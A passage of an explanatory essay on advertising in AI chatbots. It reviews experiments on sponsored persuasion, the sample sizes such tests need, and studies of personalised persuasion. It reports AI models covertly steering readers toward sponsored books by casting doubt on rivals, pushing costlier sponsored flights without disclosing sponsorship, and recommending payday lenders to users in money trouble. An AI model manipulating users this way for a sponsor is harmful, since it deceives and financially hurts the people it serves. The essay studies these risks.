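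Persuasion had a much larger effect, raising the share of readers who chose a sponsored book 34 percentage points above the share in the chat that only placed it first. The researchers ran the chatbot on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. In the persuasion version, the share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude. No two models differed significantly once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, but with only about 80 readers per model, they could easily have missed a real difference.

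Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosure would reduce the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with disclosure, but the confidence interval runs from 15.2 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the warning and label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The researchers also recruited the disclosure group in February, after the persuasion group had finished, so readers weren't assigned to the two groups entirely at random. More than half of the readers in the disclosure group still chose a sponsored book, which shows that a label can leave a great deal of influence in place.

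### How the chatbots steered readers

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' tactics into eleven kinds, some that make a book more attractive and some that make it less so. They compared how often the chatbots used each tactic on sponsored books and on the rest. In the persuasion version, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often when describing sponsored books. They also linked these books to the reader's stated tastes (65 points more often) and promoted them as popular (33 points). They seldom made claims that the catalogue showed to be false (3 points).

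The chatbots described the other books less favorably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add a doubt or warning, such as "a clever thriller, though it takes a while to get going", and 42 points more likely to give a flat description that offered no reason to read the book. Since the software had picked the sponsored books at random, differences this large can't reflect the quality of the books. The chatbots would also fail Klenk's carelessness test, because they were instructed to make the sponsored books more attractive in whatever way seemed most effective.

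Raising doubts about rival books was the best predictor of readers' choices. Other things being equal, readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about every rival and never about the sponsored book than when it treated them alike. The difference was 18.9 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 11.8 points for appeals to the reader's own tastes. Lavish praise did not predict choices, probably because almost every sponsored book received it, leaving few chats without it for comparison.

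These figures are correlations, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. If a reader asks for a gentle mystery and the sponsored book is the only gentle one of the five, an honest assistant would warn her that the other four are violent, but she would probably have chosen the sponsored one even without the warning. To find out whether raising doubts about the other books changes people's minds, researchers would have to randomly assign which chats include those doubts.

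In the hidden version, the chatbots used most of these tactics less. The gap for doubts fell from 55 points to 38, and the gap for thin descriptions fell from 42 to 8. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such changes account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points by which hidden persuasion fell short of open persuasion. But the models evened out the length of their descriptions because their instructions also told them to.

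### Whether readers still wanted their books

After choosing a book, each reader could keep it or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues then explained the promotion, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
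| Persuasion with disclosure | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before the explanation, the groups didn't differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had really convinced readers, because readers pushed into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar.

However, the choice is a weak test of harm. Readers made it while the chatbot's praise was still fresh, so someone who had been talked into overrating a book would keep it. The offer of one dollar also misses some losses. A reader steered from a book worth $6 to her to one worth $4 has lost $2 in value, but she would still refuse the dollar. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so it contained few bad books for a chatbot to recommend. The same tactics could do much more damage if a chatbot used them to promote bad loans.

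The explanation changed some readers' minds. In the persuasion version, 26 of the about 152 readers who had kept their book now gave it up, or roughly one in six, and five readers switched the other way. With search placement, only 10 of about 133 gave up their book. Some of those who gave up their book may have realised they had overrated it, while others may have liked it as much as before but resented the deception. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

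The disclosure group's rate also fell by 5 points, even though the researchers had warned these readers and labelled the books. The full explanation apparently added important information. Readers can tell from a "Sponsored" label that someone is promoting a book, but not that the chatbot has been finding fault with the other four.

The influence did not show up in readers' ratings of the chatbot. On a five-point scale, they gave the same score, about 4.16, to the chat that only placed sponsored books first and the chat that pushed them. OpenAI's trust figures could likewise have stayed steady despite a strong influence.

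### How many readers noticed

Before the explanation, Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Version | Reported bias | Share of their picks that were sponsored | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
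| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy of everyone's picks, counting readers who reported no bias as zero. The scores are low mainly because few readers noticed the persuasion. Those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

Even the 22.3% may overstate how many readers noticed the persuasion. About 11% reported bias when the system only placed books first, and many of them were probably guessing. Only about one additional reader in ten therefore seems to have noticed bias because of the persuasion.

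Hidden persuasion was the experiment's clearest case of hidden influence. It doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with chance, but readers were not significantly more likely to report bias than with placement alone. They also had no easy way to discover the persuasion, because the chatbot was instructed not to tell them.

The disclosure figures are harder to interpret. All of these readers had received a warning, but only 39.9% reported bias. Some may have missed the label, while others may have seen it and thought a shop that openly labels its promotions isn't biased. The question was about bias, so it didn't measure how many people noticed the label. Other researchers have tested labels more directly, with mixed designs and different kinds of ads.

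### From the experiment to real ads

The 61.2% figure doesn't apply to the labelled ads that ChatGPT now shows below its answers. It came from models told to persuade, whereas OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. None of the five versions included a separate ad. Chat placement comes closest because the chatbot didn't argue for the sponsored books, but it still listed them unlabelled among its own recommendations.

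The persuasion versions show what could happen if a company let sponsors influence the answers themselves. The disclosure version also partly resembles OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which openly represent a business. But someone who opens a chat with a hotel's agent knows that it is there to sell her a room. The readers were talking to a shopping assistant that offered to help them choose among many books, so they had more reason to expect impartial advice. The 55.5% figure is a good reason to test Sponsored Agents, but it isn't an estimate of how well they work.

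Every reader had to choose a book, so the experiment measured which book people chose, not whether they would have bought one at all. A chatbot may easily switch someone from one novel to another but fail to sell her a mattress she doesn't need. The readers also spent none of their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a person about to spend $1,000 would probably look up the product first.

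Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a real shop. The chatbot promoted randomly chosen books, which often didn't suit the reader, whereas a real advertiser would try to reach people likely to want its product. The chatbots also knew only what readers told them in one session. Over months of use, people might come to trust a chatbot more, or they might catch it steering them and stop listening.

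### Whether models steer people after a mild suggestion

Salvi and colleagues gave their models explicit orders, but a company might only hint at what it wants. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such a hint. Each model played a travel assistant on a booking site. In the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the chatbot, the researchers suggested giving priority to certain airlines but didn't require it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

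Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found broadly similar behaviour in twelve models, most of them not in the original test.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Neither group gains anything from paying an extra $600, though one could see the difference as considerate because the expense hurts a rich traveller less.

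In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn. They described the models' choices with this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The number α measures how inclined the model generally is to recommend the sponsored flight, β how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ how much it responds to the company's earnings. Because c₁ is smaller than c₂, a model with a high β is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, especially to someone with little money.

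Most models tended strongly to favour the sponsored flight. Their recommendations varied more consistently with the user's wealth than with the commission, which Wu and colleagues set at 1%, 10% or 20%. A human agent would probably push harder for 20% than for 1%. The models seem to have followed the suggestion itself, regardless of how much the company would earn. However, a model that already recommends the sponsored flight almost every time can't recommend it much more often when the commission rises.

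Wu and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user asks to book a particular airline that isn't sponsored. GPT-5.1 mentioned the more expensive sponsored flight in 88% of these cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored option, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots also rarely told outright falsehoods, so a check for false claims would miss most of the steering in both experiments.

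The most worrying test resembles Carol's loan ad. Users described serious money troubles to ten models that had been instructed to promote payday lenders, whose short, expensive loans can trap people in debt, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, although it had sometimes recommended the more expensive flight. So a model can follow some commercial suggestions but refuse one that would hurt the user.

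No people took part in these tests, so they show what models recommend, not what anyone buys. They also compare flights only by price, while a real traveller might pay more to avoid a night in an airport. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Together, the two experiments suggest that a hint can change what a model recommends and that a model given forceful orders can change what people choose. Neither tested whether a hint alone can change what people choose.

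### Sales data from real chatbot ads

There is little public evidence on whether deployed chatbot ads increase sales, and most of it comes from companies that sell ads or measure their results. The best evidence would come from a lift study, a randomised experiment in which the platform withholds an ad from some users. Google and Meta offer advertisers such studies. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had no independent measurement partners as of June 2026 and that advertisers relied on OpenAI's own tracking tools. BlueAlpha sells measurement, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap. But it also acknowledges that a platform's figures can be too low as well as too high, and describes a case where advertising had contributed far more than the platform reported.

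Clicks are easy to count, but like sales figures, they don't show what an ad caused. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* argues that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward.

Thrad's *ChatGPT Ads ROI* (2026) reports a click rate of 0.91% for ChatGPT's ads, compared with 6.4% for Google's, but says that people who click on ads in ChatGPT are more likely to buy. Thrad is in the advertising business, and its figures don't show whether the ads caused the purchases. The low click rate suggests that people can resist these ads, though an ad can influence someone who never clicks. The higher purchase rate could mean that the ads are persuasive, or that only people who have already decided to buy click on them.

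Thrad also reports that Microsoft found a 73% higher click rate for Copilot's ads than for traditional search, while Microsoft gave EMARKETER a figure of 153%. The periods or definitions may differ, but a gap this large shows that readers can learn little from such a figure without knowing how the company calculated it.

Qiu and Mei cite an analysis of 973 online shops over twelve months. Visitors who arrived through unpaid links in ChatGPT were more likely to buy, and brought in more revenue per visit, than visitors from paid ads on social media. This suggests that people often consult ChatGPT when they are close to buying. The analysis doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the purchases, and the visitors from ChatGPT hadn't clicked on ads.

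Accounts from the advertising industry conflict. The agency Mindgruve took part in OpenAI's closed test from February to April 2026. Its *30 Days on ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that the results "lagged the hype" and that there were fewer opportunities to show ads than the agency had expected. By contrast, *Open AI Ads Work* (2026), from the measurement company INCRMNTAL, claimed the first proof that the ads bring in additional business. It argued that someone who asks ChatGPT for a recommendation is at an earlier stage of deciding than someone who searches an app store. Neither account can settle how large the effect is, because Mindgruve had no control group and INCRMNTAL sells the kind of analysis on which its claim rests.

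OpenAI could measure whether promotion in a chat changes what people buy, because large platforms already run experiments on a suitable scale. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a platform that randomly varied the number of ads in its app search results. Over 66 days, the experiment covered more than 5 million users, who installed 377,425 apps through ads and about 15.5 million other apps. The method would carry over to chatbots, though the results don't, because these were search ads.

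### How many people a test needs

Experiments on real ads have to be large because most people who see an ad don't buy the product. Suppose 1.0% of people who don't see an ad for boots buy a pair, compared with 1.1% of those who do. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but it raises sales by a tenth. If ten million people saw the ad, the shop would sell 10,000 more pairs.

A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

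n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average purchase rate of the two groups, and d is the difference between their rates that the experimenter hopes to detect. For the boots, p is 0.0105 and d is 0.001, so n is 16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 ÷ 0.000001, or about 166,000 people per group.

The number 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Meeting both conditions requires a true difference about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the observed difference would typically vary by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting d equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/d², which rounds to the formula above.

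Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 readers per group in the book experiment, which by the same formula is enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

| Comparison | Rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Chat placement and persuasion | 26.8% and 61.2% | About 33 |
| Persuasion with and without disclosure | 55.5% and 61.2% | About 1,200 |
| Search placement and chat placement | 22.4% and 26.8% | About 1,500 |
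| No boots ad and boots ad | 1.0% and 1.1% | About 166,000 |

The experiment was more than large enough to detect the effect of persuasion, but too small to reliably detect a label effect or a difference between chat and search of the size it observed. A test of the boots ad with 400 people per group would be far too small, since only about four people in each group would be expected to buy.

Even 166,000 may be too few if many people in the ad group never see the ad. If only one in ten sees it, the average difference between the groups shrinks to 0.01 points. Because the formula squares the difference, the test then needs about 100 times as many people, or roughly 16 million per group. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by recording when it would have shown the ad to someone in the control group, and comparing only those people with the people who saw it. An outside researcher couldn't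 do this without OpenAI's help.

Small tests can also make an ad look more effective than it is. With 400 people per group and a normal purchase rate of 1.0%, a result would be statistically significant only if the ad appeared to more than double sales. If the ad really increases sales by 10%, an advertiser who gets a significant result from a test this size has, by chance, greatly overestimated the effect. These advertisers are also more likely to publish their results.

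## Measuring what personal data adds to persuasion

An ad can persuade people without using any information about them, as most posters do. So evidence that a chatbot sells well doesn't show that private chats helped it sell. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbots often linked sponsored books to a reader's stated tastes, but they also used many other tactics, so the experiment can't show how much the personalisation contributed. Someone judging a personalised ad needs to know how much more it persuades than a good ad that ignores the person. The company would lose that much persuasive power if it stopped using past chats.

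### Three ads for the same boots

Suppose a shop sells walking boots, and a chatbot company knows that Daniel is a birdwatcher. The shop could show him an ad about boots quiet enough for a bird hide. It could show him an equally well-written generic ad about dry feet and a long guarantee. Or it could show him an ad written for somebody else, such as a runner who cares about speed. Researchers could assign many people like Daniel at random to one of these ads or to no ad. Here are some invented results:

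| What people see | Share who buy |
|---|---|
| No ad | 4% |
| An ad fitted to somebody else | 6% |
| A generic ad | 9% |
| An ad fitted to them | 10% |

The fitted ad has a treatment effect of 6 percentage points, but the generic ad achieves 5 of those points without any personal data. Knowing about the birdwatching adds only 1 point. An experiment that compared the fitted ad only with the wrongly fitted one would find a difference of 4 points, and a hasty reader might credit all of it to personal data. If F, G and W are the buying rates for the fitted, generic and wrongly fitted ads, then

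F − W = (F − G) + (G − W)

The shop gains F − G by knowing its customer. If it mistakes him for a runner, it loses G − W, which it can always avoid by showing the generic ad.

The wrongly fitted ad is still worth testing, because fitting an ad to someone can change it in other ways. An ad written for a birdwatcher may be more vivid than the generic one, and may sell better for that reason even to people who don't care about birds. In that case, a wrongly fitted ad, such as a vivid one written for runners, should also do well with birdwatchers. If birdwatchers respond better to the birdwatching ad than to either the runners' ad or the generic one, the fit itself probably matters.

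The wrongly fitted ad also shows what mistakes cost, and companies do make mistakes about people. If a company's guess about a customer is right with probability q, using the guess pays only if

q(F − G) > (1 − q)(G − W)

With the invented figures, q has to be above three quarters. A company that guessed right less often would sell more boots with the generic ad.

### The Facebook experiments

In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments on Facebook ads matched to people's personalities. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a substantial change in behaviour. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned users to the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides which members of that audience see the ad, and it favours people it predicts will respond.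 If the software happened to show the matched ads to keener shoppers, those ads would sell more even if their wording made no difference.

The 2017 result could still be right, but the objection offers another explanation that the sales figures can't rule out. Anyone who compared two advertising campaigns in ChatGPT would face the same problem, because OpenAI's software chooses who sees each ad.

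### Experiments that favour fitted messages

Later researchers avoided this problem by choosing which messages people saw. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested messages written by OpenAI's models on 1,788 people in seven small studies. For example, they requested one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and measured participants' personalities with a questionnaire. In a study of 192 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extravert's ad. In a stricter study, each of 320 people saw only one of the two ads. They rated an ad that matched their personality as more effective, but the match made no clear difference to what they said they would pay.

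Most of these studies compared messages fitted to different sorts of people, so they measured something close to F − W. Only the last study included generic ads. The researchers had measured the personalities of 297 people months earlier. ChatGPT then wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers to suit each person's most unusual trait. For some, this meant asking for a sneaker ad for a person who is "disorganized and careless". The generic ads came from a one-line request that described no particular person. Matz and colleagues conclude from the whole series that personalised messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. That may be right, but most of the studies can't separate the benefit of a good fit from the harm of a bad one.

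*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) used ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model scored how well each ad would appeal to people high in openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new experiences. The researchers put these scores and participants' own openness scores on the same scale, then calculated the distance between them. In samples of 440 and 804 people, this distance helped to predict how persuasive people found an ad. This method has no generic ad either, and it measures people's opinions of the ads, not what they did afterwards.

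Meguellati and colleagues tested phone ads written for people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. On a five-point scale of intention to buy, the AI-written openness ad scored 4.14 among people high in openness and 3.69 among the other participants. The neuroticism ad did no better with the people it was written for, scoring 3.77 among them and 4.15 among everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

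These figures compare how different people respond to the same ad, so open people may simply be keener on new phones. The result for neuroticism still suggests that an advertiser can't sell to worriers just by asking a model to write ads for them. But we can't infer from it how they would respond to a frightening ad at a bad moment, like the sleep supplement ad that Carol saw at two in the morning.

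### A debate and a correction

Two of the researchers behind the book experiment had earlier tested personalisation in live debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another human or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

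The researchers compared the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Against GPT-4 with personal information, the odds were 81.2% higher than against a human without it. That figure combines the effect of the model with the effect of the information. Against GPT-4 without personal information, the odds were 21.9% higher than against a human without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the information. The result is about 1.487, so personal information raised the odds of agreeing more with GPT-4 by about 48.7%.

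The original article reported that this increase was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and 0.05 is the usual limit for significance. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and raised the P value to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher odds, so the information may have done nothing, or it may have more than doubled GPT-4's odds. Each of the two GPT-4 groups had 150 debates, too few to tell which.

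The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information persuaded people better than human opponents did, but it no longer shows that GPT-4 needed the information to do so. Human opponents who received the same information did no better than those without it, which suggests that a few demographic facts are hard to use well in a ten-minute debate.

### Large tests with small gains

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend an experiment in which they found no advantage from personalisation. A language model tailored political messages to people's demographic attributes, such as age, race, gender and party, but these messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that this result was to be expected with simple demographics, and that richer psychological information would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts answer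 that demographic attributes strongly shape political opinions and are easier for real campaigns to obtain than personality scores. But they agree that their model personalised the messages only slightly, and they think other methods may succeed.

A much larger experiment then found an effect, though a tiny one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults take part in three studies of AI persuasion on 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

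- They gave the model the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the person's own written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
- They trained a second model to predict, from the same information, which of several possible replies would persuade the person most.

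On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, so personalisation added only about a twentieth of the basic effect. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29 points.

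An average can hide large effects on a few people. If personalisation moved one person in fifty by 20 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.4 points. The small average is good evidence that personal data doesn't make AI irresistible to everybody, but weaker evidence about someone in Carol's position, whom an advertiser might reach through one particular fear.

Personalisation can also backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to judge a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read the experts' advice and then talked to an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that argued against it. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, these references made it less persuasive, and confidence in the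 experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than it did without them. When the tone was warm, with praise and emojis, the references did not make the assistant less persuasive.

One possible reason is that the references made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods. The assistant also announced that it was drawing on the person's background, which may have sounded like a sales technique. A subtler system wouldn't announce this. People's decisions hardly depended on which version they got. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget turned against it.

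Yazan and colleagues also describe experiments by Lin and colleagues that show why the generic message is necessary. In three experiments on political persuasion, the chatbot tailored its answers to people's preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received answers without personalisation, and found no significant difference between the groups.

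The best-known meta-analysis in this area, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), compares AI with human persuaders rather than personalised messages with generic ones. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the persuasiveness of language models and humans differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment, personalised anything.

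### Ten cents for charity

Two experiments on giving used all three types of message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts, and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one was generic, and one suited someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for young, secular, left-wing women. Participants could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus.

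In the first experiment, with 658 people, the wrongly fitted posts raised the least money, but the fitted posts did not raise significantly more than the generic ones. Comparing only the fitted and wrongly fitted posts would have overestimated the value of personal data. In the second experiment, with 642 people, the fitted posts did raise more than the generic ones.

| Second experiment | Fitted | Generic | Wrongly fitted |
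|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness from 1 to 7, AI-written posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Reaction from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), AI-written posts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fitted posts drew larger donations than generic posts, which did no better than wrongly fitted ones. In ratings of the AI-written posts, however, fitted posts did no better than generic ones, and wrongly fitted posts did worse. People may respond to a fitted appeal in ways that their ratings don't capture, or the donation result may be partly luck, since the first experiment didn't find it. The difference in donations between fitted and generic posts was also very small, at 2.6% of ten cents, or about a quarter of a cent.

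Donating is closer to buying something than giving an opinion is, because people gave up real money. But giving away a cent of an unexpected bonus is much easier than spending $900 on a mattress. The readers also didn't know about the personalisation and saw each post only once, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to an advertiser that seemed to know them.

### Hidden signals from the body

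Personal data can also include things that people don't know they are revealing. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put virtual reality headsets on 24 people and had them discuss their opinions with a chatbot that took the other side. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, and was told to guess the person's state and adapt its tone. People rated the persuasiveness of these conversations at 3.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.33 for conversations without the measurements. Over the whole study, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

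That is a large effect for such a small study, but it may not come from the chatbot reading people correctly. The chatbot received the measurements and the instruction to adapt together, so we can't tell what effect either would have had alone. When it had both, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise, and firm statements may persuade people better than questions do.

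Wei and colleagues could also have tested a mismatched message by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data. If it had persuaded people just as well, the effect would not have depended on their own bodily signals. OpenAI doesn't list bodily signals among the information it uses for ads, so for now the experiment is more relevant to possible future advertising than to ChatGPT.

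### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Matz and colleagues mostly compared well-matched messages with badly matched ones, the 81.2% from the debates came from comparing a machine with people, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with unpersonalised ones. Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement, especially for the debates. Several real differences between the experiments probably matter too.

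**The quality of the generic message.** A dull message is easier to improve than a good one. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailoring human-written posts to their readers raised the average reaction from 0.34 to 0.43. Generic AI-written posts already scored 0.65, and tailoring them made no significant difference. If models keep getting better at writing for a general audience, personal data may do less to improve an ad's wording.

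**The kind of data.** Teeny and Matz expect psychological traits to work better than demographics, which are often a poor guide to what a person cares about. A 60-year-old man may want running shoes, and a shop couldn't infer that from his age. But nobody has confirmed their prediction by comparing the two kinds of data in one large experiment. Matz and colleagues found no clear benefit from matching ads to agreeableness, so personality scores don't always help.

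**Politics and products.** Many people already hold firm political opinions, while someone who wants a holiday may be happy to hear about either a beach or a museum, which gives an advertiser more room to find an appeal that suits them. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal information clearly beat human opponents on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong. Yet the people judging the flood barriers had no earlier opinions, and references to their backgrounds still didn't help. The studies of products also tend to use ratings, small samples and mismatched ads, so the difference between the results for politics and products may partly reflect how researchers study each.

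**One message or a dialogue.** A chatbot can adapt to someone without any stored information. If Daniel says his last boots leaked, it can talk about waterproofing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinions about 3 to 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, which is seven or eight times what personalisation added. Part of this advantage may come from answering the person's particular doubts, although a conversation also lasts longer and contains more arguments. Stored information might add little to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which can adapt during a conversation. It might help more with a separate ad that has one fixed sentence.

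The stricter iPhone study suggests that people who call a message persuasive won't necessarily pay more for the product. Advertisers care about purchases, and so does anyone worried about Carol's debts.

### Would chat histories do better?

Hitzig worries about years of private conversation, which contain far more than an age group or a personality score. Carol's history includes when her insomnia began, what she has already tried and how much she can afford. It might also show which arguments have changed her mind before. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that personalisation may need richer data than their experiment used. So one could reasonably argue that the small effects found so far are weak evidence of what a chatbot company could do.

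However, chat histories may not make a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their views on the subject being discussed. Those explanations are more relevant than most of what someone's old chats contain, but they still added less than 1 point. Much of the useful information may also be in the current conversation. If Carol asks which mattresses suit side sleepers on a budget, a contextual ad can already offer her a cheap mattress for side sleepers, and her chats from March might add little.

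Old chats can also be misleading. Carol may have asked about diabetes because her mother has it, or about cribs because a friend was pregnant. She may have found a job since May. By the earlier formula, such mistakes matter only if a wrongly fitted ad does worse than a generic one. Caffier and colleagues found this effect on donations in one of their two experiments. But they deliberately made their wrong profiles the opposite of the true ones, and a chatbot company's errors would usually be milder.

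The experiments also differ from ChatGPT in that researchers have mostly fixed what they were promoting and changed the wording, while OpenAI uses past chats to help decide which ad appears. Choosing the right product could matter much more than finding the right words for it, since someone who bought a mattress last week is unlikely to buy another, however well the ad is worded. Better choices might also be good for the user, but the same method could be used to show loan ads to someone desperate for money. Experiments that change only the wording can't measure either effect.

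No published experiment appears to compare ads or other persuasion attempts tailored to people's chat histories with generic ones. The nearest evidence comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, their answers to a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a third.

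People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but the chatbots with personal information gained no advantage. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. In the group whose chatbot had memory, old chats can't have caused this, because there weren't any yet. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise may have changed how the chatbot behaved.

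Two other results point the other way. In a final task, participants decided which of the chatbot's suggested uses for a household object to accept. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, but no more of the impossible ones. The rate at which people revealed personal information also grew faster with the memory chatbot, so a chatbot that uses past conversations may end up with more personal information. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, in which some differences will appear by chance, and neither shows that people would buy something they didn't want.

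Five days of conversation on a set topic is also a poor substitute for years of chats that people started for their own reasons. Finding out whether influence builds up over a longer time requires field evidence.

### The missing experiment

A chatbot company could measure how much its users' histories add to an ad's persuasiveness. When a user who had agreed to the study had a conversation suitable for an ad, the company would randomly assign them to one of five groups.

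| Group | Information used for the ad |
|---|---|
| No ad | None |
| Contextual ad | The current conversation |
| Demographic ad | The current conversation, with age, gender and location |
| Own history | The current conversation, with the user's past chats |
| Stranger's history | The current conversation, with another user's past chats |

Comparing the own-history group with the contextual group would show what past chats add. Comparing it with the demographics group would test the claim that chats are the richer source. The group shown ads based on a stranger's history would show whether the user's own facts matter, or whether any long history leads the software to produce more striking ads. The company would have to reduce the stranger's history to broad themes, because the ads could otherwise reveal the stranger's secrets.

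The same model should write all the ads at the same length, and reviewers who don't know which ads are contextual should check that those are as well made as the rest. Half of the participants could see the same product with different wording, and the other half could see different products described in the same style. This would separate the effect of choosing the right words from the effect of choosing the right product.

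A real test would have to be large. Suppose 1.10% of people buy after a contextual ad and 1.15% after an ad based on their own history. The rule of thumb used for the boots ad gives

16 × 0.01125 × 0.98875 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 712,000

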